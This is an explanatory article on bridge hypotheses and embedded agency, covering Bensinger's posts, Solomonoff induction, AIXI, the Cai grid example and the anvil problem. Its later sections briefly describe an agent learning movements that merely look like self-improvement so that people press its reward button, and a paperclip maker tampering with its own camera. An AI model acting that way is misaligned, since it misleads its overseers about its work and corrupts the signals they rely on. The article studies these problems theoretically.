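# Bridge hypotheses: how an agent links its sensory data to a model of the world that contains it

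## What a bridge hypothesis is and why an agent needs one

A bridge hypothesis is an agent's uncertain belief about how the data it receives corresponds to the things its theories describe. The idea belongs to the theory of agency, which studies how an ideal reasoner would learn from data and choose actions. It matters most when the reasoner is a physical object made of the same stuff as everything it reasons about.

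Suppose a robot's camera puts the number 200 into the robot's memory. The robot also has a theory of the world, which describes atoms, a lamp made of atoms, and light that leaves the lamp and strikes other atoms. The number 200 doesn't appear in this theory. Even a complete physical description of the room, including every electron in the memory chip, would not specify which arrangement of charges the robot registers as 200. The robot needs something to connect the number to the theory before it can use the number as evidence for or against the theory.

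The 200 is a percept, one item of the data an agent updates on, in the agent's internal format. The theory of atoms and lamps is a world model, a hypothesis about what exists and the laws by which it changes, with no reference to the agent's data. A bridge rule is any rule that matches percepts to states of the world model, such as "numbers above 128 go with a lit lamp". The rule is a bridge axiom if the designer builds it in so that no evidence can change it, and a bridge hypothesis if the agent gives it a probability and revises that probability on evidence.

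The vocabulary of bridges comes from Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), a LessWrong forum post. Bensinger counts an agent as believing something if it weights its predictions and selects its actions as though it believed it, whether or not the agent is conscious or very clever.

### Why percepts and world models do not fit together by themselves

Bensinger calls the mismatch a type error, a programmer's term for an operation on incompatible kinds of thing, such as adding a number to a name. Describing the world in sensory terms, with red patches in the model instead of atoms, would hide the mismatch without removing it. The red that the agent registers and the red that it supposes to be in the world would still be separate things, and the second can exist where the agent sees nothing. It also would not help if percepts happened to have exactly the shape of the world's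 basic constituents, because the agent could never be certain that those constituents were basic.

A bridge may link a percept to whatever in the surroundings caused it. For example, it may link the percept 200 to a lit lamp. For Cai, the grid creature in Bensinger's post, a bridge links a colour to the shade of a neighbouring tile. A bridge may also link a percept to the agent's own hardware, such as 200 to certain charges in a memory chip. People took a long time to find their own bridge of this second sort. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people needed microscopes and had to examine the brains of others to correct him.

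An AI might have an easier time forming a bridge hypothesis. Suppose it can decode its visual field into bits, and then looks at its own chips under a microscope and finds transistors at positive or negative voltage. It still has to find out whether positive voltage corresponds to 1 or to 0, but that is the only question left, and it is about as simple as a bridge hypothesis can get.

Percepts can also come from outside the senses. For example, a reading of how much memory is in use is evidence that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. A bridge hypothesis can also run in the other direction, linking a decision the agent registers internally to the movement of a motor. An agent that wants to predict its own behaviour needs that link as much as it needs the one from lamp to number.

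Bensinger argues that designers should not install a bridge rule as an axiom, because they do not know the correct rule with certainty. They are not infinitely confident, for example, that quantum field theory is the final account of what their chips are made of, and preventing the machine from revising the rule would not justify more confidence than they have. The argument seems strongest where hardware changes, since a rule that was correct at the factory becomes wrong when somebody swaps the camera.

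[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The argument is strongest where hardware changes: a rule that was right at the factory goes wrong on the day somebody swaps the camera."]

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger defends bridge hypotheses despite their inelegance. He concedes that permanently separating them from physical hypotheses is risky, since a designer may penalise complexity too much in one category and too little in the other. But he argues that an agent cannot learn without them. Learning takes one process that delivers updates and another that receives them. An agent without the first has only frozen memories, and an agent without the second has no memory or expectations at all. An agent with both but no bridge gathers data and throws it away, because none of it ever bears on its beliefs.

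A commenter under the first post objected that an agent doesn't logically need a bridge hypothesis. It could write each hypothesis as a program that predicts its next percept, with no separate part for the world, and the type error would disappear. The objection is correct about prediction, and the best-known formal theory of learning does exactly this.

### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is prediction by weighing every program that could have produced the data, with shorter programs counting for more. Write *x* for the data so far, *T* for a universal machine (one that can run any program), and ℓ(*p*) for the length of program *p* in bits. The prior weight of *x* is

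$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,T(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it, and each additional bit halves its prior probability.

Suppose only two programs fit the data 01010101. One prints 01 forever, and the other prints 01 four times, then 1s forever. If their lengths are 10 and 13 bits (invented figures), their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the short program is ruled out and the long one has all the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the two halves of the method to Epicurus, who taught that we should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

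Marcus Hutter added actions to Solomonoff induction. His agent AIXI, which is idealised and uncomputable, uses this induction to maximise expected reward. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes its cycle. AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Then the next cycle begins. Each hypothesis is a program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts.

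For deterministic programs the decision rule comes down to this. Strike out every program that would have printed a different history. Give each survivor a weight *w(q)* proportional to 2^(−ℓ(*q*)). Then score each policy π, a plan that fixes an action for every possible history, by

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{q}w(q)\,\big[r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_m\big]_{q,\pi}$$

where the bracket holds the rewards that *q* prints from now until the last cycle *m* if the agent follows π. AIXI performs the first action of the best policy and repeats the calculation in the next cycle. The version in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) also discounts later rewards. A computable relative, AIXItl, limits programs to length *l* and to computing time *t* per cycle.

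*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when environments are weighted by Solomonoff's prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

### Two machines and one fixed bridge

AIXI's framework treats the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange bits. Each has an input tape, a work tape for its calculations and an output tape. Whatever one machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape. Suppose the environment follows a fixed rule in which each reply depends only on the bit it just received. There are four such rules: always 0, always 1, copy the bit, or flip it. If the agent sends a 1 and gets back a 1, only "always 1" and "copy" remain possible. An agent that wants 1s can now send 1 forever without needing to know which of the two is true.

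The only bridge in this arrangement is the axiom that the agent senses *n* at the next step exactly when the environment program prints *n*. AIXI does not assign this axiom a probability or consider alternatives to it. A program may simulate a whole physical universe and then read off the bits at one place in it, and another commenter on Bensinger's post argued that this reading-off step is a bridge that AIXI finds unaided. The argument has some merit, but the step is inside the program, which AIXI weighs as a whole, and the rewards AIXI adds up are printed numbers, whatever the simulated universe contains.

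The two-machine picture also has a weakness in how it treats work tapes. The environment cannot reach the agent's work tape, so no hypothesis describes damage to the agent's reasoning. This leads to the standard worry that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer. An agent that models itself as separate from the world, connected to it only by an input and an output channel, is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

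*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. AIXI is the paper's model of Alexei. Emmy plays real life. She is smaller than her environment, is made of the same parts, and has no well-defined input or output channels.

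In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown computable environment, but he meant only that the agent interacts with it. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, one AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains another. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to state the commonly alleged embeddedness failures precisely and prove that they occur.

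### Naturalized induction

Naturalized induction is the problem of defining learning from data for an agent that treats itself and its data as physical parts of the world. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020), a collection of his posts on the subject, adds that the agent's hypotheses must also be reducible to the physics they posit.

This form of the problem began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posted his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then turned the material into five posts. Yudkowsky and others commented on the drafts, and the posts appeared on LessWrong between December 2013 and March 2014. According to a note under the first post, the aim was to write up open problems while using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

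Readers of the Facebook thread asked whether Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already solved the problem in their 2012 paper on space-time embedded intelligence. That paper gives the agent a tape inside the environment, which the environment can overwrite, but Yudkowsky still considered the design basically Cartesian. One participant replied that the separate tape was only a visual aid, since the environment treats it like any other tape. That answers the complaint about the tape, but not Yudkowsky's other complaint, that the equations contain no bridging law and do not begin to explain how an agent would represent itself within a universe.

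### Choosing actions with a bridge

A goal such as "keep the room lit" concerns the world, so AIXI's sum of rewards cannot express it directly. One can adapt the rule by replacing each environment program with a pair, a world model *W* and a bridge *B*, and replacing the rewards with a utility *u* that scores worlds:

$$V(a)=\sum_{(W,B)}P(W,B\mid e_1,\dots,e_t)\;u(W_a)$$

Here *e*₁ to *e*ₜ are the percepts so far, and *W*ₐ is the world that results if the agent takes action *a*. (An embedded agent also needs the outgoing half of the bridge, from decision to motor, to work out *W*ₐ.) A natural prior for a pair is 2^(−ℓ(*W*)−ℓ(*B*)), which penalizes complexity in both parts, though how to weight the two penalties relative to each other is an open question.

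Percepts enter this formula only through the probabilities, not the utility. The bridge hypothesis therefore determines which world the agent believes it is improving.

The action that the robot with the camera chooses can depend on which bridge hypothesis it finds more probable. The robot values a lit room at 1 and a dark one at 0, and it can press a switch that toggles the lamp. Before looking, it considers the lamp equally likely to be on or off. It gives probability 0.9 to the bridge "high numbers go with light" and 0.1 to the reverse, as in a photographic negative. The camera then delivers a high reading of 200. Either the lamp is on and the normal bridge is correct, with probability 0.9, or the lamp is off and the reversed bridge is correct, with probability 0.1. Leaving the switch alone therefore has an expected value of 0.9, and pressing it has an expected value of 0.1, so the robot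 leaves it alone. If the probabilities of the two bridges were swapped, the robot would press the switch, even with the same percept and the same goal.

If the lamp was in fact on, pressing the switch darkens the room and the number falls to 5. Under the reversed bridge, a low number means light, so the robot counts the action as a success. The normal bridge predicts the same fall, so pressing the switch can never expose the mistake.

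The robot could test which bridge is right by covering the lens with its gripper. If the reading is 200 again beforehand, the reversed bridge implies that the room is dark and that covering the lens should change nothing, while the normal bridge predicts a drop. When the number drops, a robot that treats its bridge as a hypothesis abandons the reversed one. A robot that holds the reversed bridge as an axiom has to interpret the drop as an increase in light, so it changes its physics instead and looks for a model of the world in which grippers give off light.

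## A creature on a grid with two explanations of the same colours

Cai, the creature that Bensinger invented for *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, receives nothing except colours. So far it has received four groups of four, where C stands for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai's task is to predict the fifth group. It has to guess both the laws of its world and the bridge from the same sixteen colours, whereas the robot with the camera knew how its lamp worked and was unsure only of the bridge.

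Cai starts by assuming that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change in steps by fixed laws, where each tile's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. The grid is three tiles by three, with nothing beyond its edges, and every tile is white, black or grey. Cai assumes it is the black tile in the middle. Tiles affect each other only across a shared edge, so the four corner tiles can't act on Cai directly, and it has to infer whatever it believes about them.

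Colours arrive four at a time and Cai touches four tiles, so it guesses that each colour corresponds to one neighbouring tile, in the order south, west, north, east. On this reading, CYYM means cyan from the south, yellow from the west and north, and magenta from the east.

### Two hypotheses that fit

Hypothesis A has a plain bridge: cyan means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey, whatever the direction. Its laws are fussier.

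- A grey tile and a white tile that share an edge exchange shades.
- However, a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile with white tiles on two opposite sides turns white, unless it touches a third white tile, in which case it stays black.

Hypothesis B keeps only the law about exchanging shades, but its bridge is more complicated. The bridge follows A's colour key, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would.

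The table below shows the history that the laws produce. Under both hypotheses, the bottom row and Cai stay black, and every other tile not in the table is white.

| Moment | Cai receives | World under A | World under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | grey in the east | grey in the east |
| 2 | CYYY | grey in the north-east corner | grey in the north-east corner |
| 3 | CYCM | grey in the east, black in the north | grey in the east and north |
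| 4 | CYYY | grey in the north-east corner | grey in both upper corners |
| 5 | not yet known | grey in the east, black in the north: CYCM | grey in the east, north and west: CMCM |

The hypotheses diverge between moments 2 and 3. At moment 2, both place a single grey tile in the north-east corner, where Cai can't see it. Under A, the northern tile has a white corner on one side and a grey corner on the other, so it turns black, while the grey moves down to the east. Under B, the grey corner touches two white tiles, and both turn grey. Cai receives cyan from the north either way, from a black tile under A and a grey one under B.

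The number of grey tiles changes in B, even though its law describes only exchange, because one grey tile beside two white ones turns both of them grey. The count in B runs 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, while A, which has extra laws, keeps exactly one grey tile throughout.

The two predictions for the fifth group differ only in the patch from the west, which is yellow under A and magenta under B. Cai could decide between A and B by waiting one step, if it didn't have to act before then.

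### The price of a bridge

Until the fifth group arrives, Cai can only compare the hypotheses by their complexity. Let each one have a prior weight proportional to

$$2^{-(\ell_{\text{world}}+k\,\ell_{\text{bridge}})}$$

where the two lengths are in bits and *k* is the exchange rate, the price of a bit of bridge in bits of world. The following lengths are invented for illustration. Say A needs 40 bits for its laws, including the starting grid, and 8 for its bridge, while B needs 20 for each.

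At *k* = 1, A totals 48 bits and B totals 40, so the odds are 2⁸, or 256, to 1 in favour of B. At *k* = 2, bridge bits count double and the totals become 56 and 60, so the odds are 2⁴, or 16, to 1 in favour of A. The odds are even at *k* = 5/3 and favour A at higher values. The four groups of colours don't change these odds, because both hypotheses predicted all of them with certainty.

One argument for *k* = 1 is that Solomonoff's prior gives every bit equal weight in a single program that simulates the world and then prints the colours. But there is no agreed rule that an agent with separate world models and bridges should also weight their bits equally. The lengths also depend on the programming language. B's exception takes fewer bits in a language with a short word for "north". Changing the language shifts description lengths by a bounded amount, which matters less as data accumulate,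 but Cai has only sixteen colours, and a shift of 8 bits is enough to erase B's lead.

One could also penalise the world model for its length and the bridge for its computing time. The idea is that physics is short to state but slow to run, while senses are messy to describe but quick to compute. However, in a giant universe where every computation runs somewhere, a long bridge that is quick to compute could pick out whichever computation happens to match the data, with little penalty.

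More data do not always make the exchange rate irrelevant, as Cai's case shows. Suppose the fifth group is CYCM, as A predicted. B is then false, but we can repair it by letting grey tiles to the west look yellow. B had no grey tile to the west before moment 5, so the repair doesn't change its earlier predictions. The repaired B predicts CYYY and CYCM alternating forever, exactly as A does. Cai can therefore never tell them apart by watching, even though A's grid contains one grey tile and the repaired B's alternates between two and three.

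If the repair adds 6 bits (again an invented figure), the repaired B totals 46 bits against A's 48 and leads by 4 to 1. If each bridge bit counts double, B trails by 16 bits, or 65,536 to 1. If Cai only watches, which explanation it favours depends entirely on how heavily bridge bits are weighted relative to the other bits.

### The apricot and the world made of patches

If the bits that specify a bridge don't count toward a hypothesis's complexity, Cai hardly needs laws at all. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes a hypothesis this would allow, in which the universe consists of a single apricot and a separate bridge links each of its atoms to some complex experience. The atoms only give the bridges something to attach experiences to. One atom is linked to CYYM, the next to CYYY, and so on, so a bridge of this kind can fit any data.

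A penalty on bridge bits eventually makes the apricot score worse than A and B. Each group is one of 3⁴ = 81 possibilities, so the bridge grows by about 6.3 bits with every group it lists. A and B stay at 48 and 40 bits as long as their predictions come true. After four groups the list takes only 25 bits, so the apricot can still beat both if its own description is short enough. After seven groups the list alone is longer than B, and after eight it is also longer than A.

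A commenter under the post considered a similar case, in which a robot might start out believing that it is a rock. This is possible because, under a sufficiently contrived code, the rock's atoms can stand for the robot's experiences. The commenter argued that the belief can't last, because a code built to fit past percepts will get the next ones wrong. That seems right about any particular code, but the robot could still switch to a longer code after every wrong prediction. The prior prevents this by reducing the weight of such a hypothesis, which in Cai's case is divided by 81 for each new group.

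Penalizing complex bridges too heavily has the opposite effect. Under the simplest bridge, a thing exists exactly when the agent experiences it, so Cai's world would contain four coloured patches and nothing else. A and B both explain the missing magenta at moment 2 by placing a grey tile in the corner, out of sight. The world of patches has no corner, so it needs a law that makes the magenta stop existing and return one step later. That law may be short, but an agent that holds this hypothesis can't represent anything it isn't currently perceiving, and a goal about hidden tiles would refer to nothing.

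Neither extreme looks like a mistake to Cai, because both fit every percept it has received. An agent reaches one or the other just by applying a badly set penalty.

### A goal about grey tiles

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) gives Cai the goal of turning as much of its surroundings as possible into grey tiles. How Cai should pursue this goal depends on the bridge hypothesis.

We can extend the original example by giving Cai one push, which it can use only at moment 3, just after receiving CYCM. The push changes the northern tile from black to grey, grey to white, or white to black. The laws then operate as usual, and Cai's score is the number of grey tiles at moment 4.

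Under A, the cyan patch means that the northern tile is black. A push turns it grey, and the laws then move the grey from the north and the east into the two upper corners, so Cai ends with two grey tiles instead of one. Under B, the northern tile is already grey. A push removes that grey, so only the eastern grey moves into its corner, and Cai ends with one grey tile instead of two.

| Hypothesis | Action | Grey tiles at moment 4 | Cai receives at moment 4 |
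|---|---|---|---|
| A | no push | 1 | CYYY |
| A | push | 2 | CYYY |
| B | no push | 2 | CYYY |
| B | push | 1 | CYYY |

A push therefore gains one grey tile if A is true and loses one if B is true. If bridge bits count the same as other bits, B is 256 times as probable as A, and the expected gain from pushing is 1/257 − 256/257, or about −0.99, so Cai should leave the tile alone. If bridge bits count double, A is 16 times as probable as B, and the expected gain is 16/17 − 1/17, or about +0.88, so Cai should push. The two calculations use the same percepts and goal, and differ only in how much bridge bits count.

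Cai's choice also depends on how it scores the outcomes. Under B, a push sends the grid back to its arrangement at moment 1, from which it recovers, so the total loss is two grey tiles. Under A, the gain continues forever, alternating between one and two extra grey tiles per moment. If Cai added up the grey tiles at every moment from 4 onwards, and expected to keep counting for at least 342 moments, it would push even at odds of 256 to 1 for B. The bridge would still affect its choice, but it would take higher odds for B to stop it from pushing.

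Pushing also lets Cai tell A from B, which Cai could not do by watching. Two moments after a push at moment 3, A predicts CMMM, while B predicts CYCM with or without its repair. In a discussion of whether our universe is a simulation, Shmi, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, proposed that we may as well give a hypothesis probability zero if we could never tell that it was true, or would do nothing differently if it were. A and the repaired B pass both parts of this severe test once Cai can push. Without the push, Cai would have no use for the difference between them.

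### Could Cai do without tiles?

The commenter who argued that an agent doesn't logically need bridges was thinking of Cai. Cai could write A as a Python program with tiles and a bridge, or just as a rule about which colours follow which, and the output would be the same. On this view, the choice of format affects efficiency but isn't a claim about how the universe works.

If Cai only watches, the commenter could have made an even stronger case. The program "print CYYM, then alternate CYYY and CYCM" makes the same predictions as A and the repaired B forever, and it should be shorter than either.

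There is one grey tile under A, and there are two or three under the repaired B. The short program contains no tiles, so it can't be used to count the grey ones, and a goal about tiles has nothing in the program to refer to.

Restating the goal in terms of percepts doesn't help much. In all four rows of the table, Cai receives the same three groups and then CYYY at moment 4. Any score that depends only on percepts up to that moment is therefore the same in every row, even though the number of grey tiles varies. Cai could count magenta patches over a longer run, but grey tiles in the corners never show up as magenta, and under B neither do those in the north. If Cai wanted magenta, it would also be content with anything that turned its patches magenta, whatever happened to the tiles.

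A defender of the percepts-only view might let the goal refer to variables inside the program. Adele_L made a similar point in the comments on *Bridge Collapse*. Bensinger had claimed that a Cartesian AI would care only about patterns in its own sensory experience. Adele_L replied that an AI with a world model corrected by its senses could surely try to make as many paperclips as possible according to that model. Bensinger agreed. He had been thinking of AIXI, and pointed to a variant by Alex Mennen that has preferences over its environment.

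So an agent can have a goal about the world without seeing itself as part of it. But someone must be able to identify which variables in its program represent the tiles and which part only turns tiles into colours, and doing so brings back the world model and the bridge rule. Bensinger also worried that a Cartesian paperclip maker might tamper with its own camera, believing it was editing reality, because it doesn't clearly distinguish the camera from the paperclips.

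A commenter under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* imagined the mirror image of AIXI, an agent that knows only about the world and records every perception as a change in its model. This agent still needs a bridge, because it needs a rule for whether to change the northern tile in its model to black or to grey when cyan arrives from the north.

A world model without a bridge also leaves the agent unsure of what it will perceive. *Algorithmic Idealism*, a mathematical approach to physical reality, starts from the question of what one should believe one will experience next. In one of its scenes, a patient has paid a company named AfterMath to simulate them on a computer later. The doctor sees nothing to be uncertain about, since the patient knows exactly what the world will contain, a human being now and a computer running a simulation later. The patient is still uncertain. Cai's question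 about its fifth group has the same form, and a complete list of tiles wouldn't answer it until Cai knew which tiles its colours came from.

A and B both describe Cai as one black tile, but a tile with three possible states can't hold the computations that produced A and B. Either Cai's reasoning takes place somewhere outside the grid, or the world is much more complicated than Cai supposes. Cai is also still a Cartesian agent, even in a world made of tiles. Bensinger recodes Cai's colours as bits (01 for cyan, 10 for magenta and 11 for yellow) and treats the tiles around it as the work tape of an environment machine, so that Cai fits the two-machine picture exactly.

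To fix this, he redraws the world as a nine-by-nine grid, with Cai as the middle three-by-three block, and supposes that still smaller patterns inside the tiles carry out its reasoning. A Cai with parts can learn that its sensor is on its left side and its motor on its right. Because it wants grey tiles, it then has a reason to protect both. It can also form a hypothesis that neither A nor B can express, in which something strikes the tiles that produce its colours and no fifth group arrives.

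## AIXI and the anvil

AIXI can't express that hypothesis either. Suppose somebody builds AIXI on a computer of unlimited power and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that the builders let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem. Bensinger discusses it in *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI.

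To avoid the experiment for the right reason, AIXI would need the hypothesis "my percepts stop when something smashes this object". AIXI can roughly represent "my percepts stop", though it may give it very little weight. "This object" is a more fundamental problem, caused by AIXI's fixed bridge. A program may describe every transistor in the computer, and AIXI may predict exactly how the wreckage would look, but nothing in the program represents the reader of its output. In Rob's example, AIXI can't consider whether the "4" it senses is the same thing as a string of bits inside one of its hypothesised programs.

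Xia asks what AIXI would expect to perceive just after the impact, and Rob isn't sure. If AIXI has only seen a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing one. If it has studied its camera, it may expect a clearer view once the lens is out of the way. If it has studied its whole body, it may expect to lift heavier things once the clumsy robot no longer hampers it.

### Programs that stop

One obvious repair is to allow programs that halt, so that AIXI can consider a world in which its percepts end. Xia also suggests adding a third symbol, DEATH, alongside 0 and 1, and deleting every program that prints anything else after DEATH.

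Rob's answer is about description length. Suppose one program predicts everything AIXI has seen in the laboratory and would go on printing percepts forever. A second version adds the clause "halt once the anvil fills the view". If the clause adds 30 bits, a figure chosen for illustration, the halting version starts with about a billionth of the other's weight. AIXI's past percepts can't change that ratio, because both versions predicted all of them. Dropping the anvil can't raise the halting version's weight either, because AIXI discards that version if percepts continue and no longer exists to update if they stop.

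Xia points out that AIXI can predict an ending when the data lead up to one. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good guess is 2 and then zeros forever. Rob agrees, but says that AIXI's history on the edge of a cliff will be a long, complicated record in which every punishment so far has eventually stopped, rather than a countdown. He compares AIXI to somebody whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning in implausible ways, and who would expect the next attempt to injure them again but not to end the universe.

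Rob's argument makes death improbable to AIXI, but that alone would not make it drop the anvil. If AIXI expected the same rewards either way, even a one-in-a-billion chance of death would deter it. But with rewards of at most 1 per cycle and 1,000 cycles left, a one-in-2³⁰ chance of losing them all lowers the expected reward by at most about a millionth of a unit. Any larger expected gain outweighs that, including gains from what AIXI might learn from the crash. The argument is also weaker against a program that simulates the whole room and reads percepts off the camera's cable, since a crushed cable might go dead in the simulation without any extra clause.

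Xia also suggests that, since AIXI counts rewards only up to a fixed last cycle, perhaps it could treat that cycle as its death. Rob replies that the programmers choose the cycle in advance, while an accident can come at any time. Another of Xia's proposals is to delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but somebody would then have to list every pattern of pixels a webcam might show just before AIXI is destroyed.

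One of Xia's proposals is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Rob thinks this fails whether or not AIXI ever tests that fear. If the fear is strong enough to prevent testing, AIXI may come to fear harmless activities too. If AIXI does test it, AIXI may conclude that its builders once kept it in an unpleasant chamber, and that this has nothing to do with anvils.

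### The missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's prior already contains something like halting programs. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a distribution with such a shortfall a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For a history *h* and an action *a*, it is

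$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

where ξ is AIXI's weighted mixture of environments and the sum covers every possible percept *e*. If AIXI gives 0.6 to a light percept and 0.3 to a dark one, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of receiving nothing. An agent of this kind acts only in response to a percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent values this kind of death exactly as it values a trap that gives zero reward forever. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum of expected rewards, so no designer has to write that zero into the agent.

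Whether death is attractive then depends on where zero lies among the possible rewards. The proofs are about AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, and some action has a value above zero, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Suppose AIμ can earn 0.6 in every cycle or drop an anvil on itself. Death is worth zero, so AIμ leaves the anvil alone. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.4 per cycle while death is still worth zero, so AIμ drops the anvil. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where probabilities add up to 1, shifting every reward by a constant changes no decision. The designer can remove the effect by including death as an explicit state whose reward shifts with the others.

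Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, which might be before it became dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

AIXI has to learn which environment it is in, and surviving misleads it about the risk of death. Its estimated chance of death correctly tends to zero in a safe, computable environment, but it also tends to zero in a risky one, along the history that AIXI actually lives through. Every risky environment has a safe twin, which is the same except that its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives the twin more weight relative to the true environment.

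If the true environment kills with probability 0.1 in each cycle, every cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the true environment against its safe twin by 0.9. Starting from even odds, AIXI favours the safe twin by about 8 to 1 after 20 cycles, and by more than 37,000 to 1 after 100. Most such agents would be dead by then, so these are the beliefs of an agent that survived by luck. The agent can't correct them, because the only evidence that could do so is its own death, after which it no longer updates.

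AIXI may still believe that an action is deadly if it never takes that action. Suppose it can either stay on a cliff top in complete safety or step off and die. As long as it stays, it gains no evidence against the hypothesis that a step would kill it. It can be confident that it will survive its current course of action without believing that it would survive every other one.

The theorems show that AIXI can represent an end to its percepts, contrary to the simplest statements of the anvil problem, but not that it expects the end after the right events. AIμ avoids the anvil because it already knows that anvils kill. AIXI has to infer that the missing probability belongs after an anvil strike, and Rob's argument about description length gives a reason to expect that it will put little there. Each blow the computer survives would make this worse, because it is evidence that blows do no harm.

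The missing probability may not represent death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a predictor that has failed. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, which could belong to any continuation of the history. They calculate expected rewards with a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities don't sum to one. For these semimeasures, it amounts to assuming the worst continuation wherever probability is missing.

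When the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so ignorance and death have the same value. In other cases, the choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3, so an agent that treats the missing probability as death chooses the safe action.

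Suppose we add that no reward below 1 is possible. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation then pays 1 in every remaining cycle, which raises the value of always taking the risk to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\big[2\cdot 2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\big]=\tfrac{4}{3}$$

and the agent now prefers the risk to playing safe. If the interaction really does end, that is a bad choice. The worst-case rule does have one advantage, which is that subtracting 1 from all rewards can't make the agent suicidal, because the worst continuation becomes worse by the same amount.

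Wyeth and Hutter also let designers replace the sum of rewards with a utility for whole histories. A designer who still interprets the missing probability as death must then choose a utility for every history that breaks off, and can't leave it at zero by accident.

### Damaged memories and useless upgrades

AIXI's difficulty with "this object" doesn't depend on how it treats silence. The environment programs can change the effects of AIXI's policy, but not the policy itself. Wyeth and Hutter write in their paper on embeddedness failures that AIXI assumes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

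Suppose a magnet is about to wipe half of the agent's memory chips. Xia suggests attaching a scanner to the hardware, and AIXI could then predict the scanner's readings perfectly. But it would still score its plans as if it would carry them out with its memory intact. As Rob stresses, AIXI always predicts that its future actions will follow from what it remembers now, whatever it learns about the chips that store those memories.

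Upgrades raise the same problem. The ideal AIXI doesn't need a better processor, but AIXItl, a computable variant, could use one to search through more programs. AIXItl can't predict that the upgrade would improve its decisions, because its hypotheses don't allow its hardware to affect them. Programmers could reward it for improving itself, but Rob objects that it would only learn which movements look enough like self-improvement to make people press the reward button.

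In a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, Adele_L suggested that this blindness might act as a safeguard. A Cartesian machine looking for more computing power might reprogram its own hardware without recognizing it, and so destroy itself. Bensinger replied that he mainly worried about Cartesian designs because he expected them never to become working general intelligences, and to use up the time of the researchers who most wanted to build something clean and transparent.

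One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts rejects most of this. The specialist argues that if somebody rewired the robot after cycle 718 so that the command for the left arm moved the right one, AIXI could learn this environment like any other. It could also learn any other computable scrambling of its commands or sensors, and no agent could cope with an uncomputable one. AIXI could upgrade every part of the robot except the chip it runs on, which already computes the uncomputable and needs no improvement. The specialist doubts that any agent, including a human, can fully understand its own workings.

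This argument is convincing for crossed wires. The point about upgrades depends on a perfect chip, so it doesn't apply to AIXItl. Damage to the part that chooses actions isn't obviously the same as a scrambled command, because AIXI may no longer choose what it would otherwise have chosen.

Another commenter imagined how AIXI might find its own brain. It notices a large computer whose outputs always match its own, and suspects that the computer is what actually affects the world. Dropping an anvil on the computer would be a destructive test, so AIXI makes a trivial change to it instead and watches for a mismatch between the outputs. Cole Wyeth has proposed a version of AIXI that makes this idea precise.

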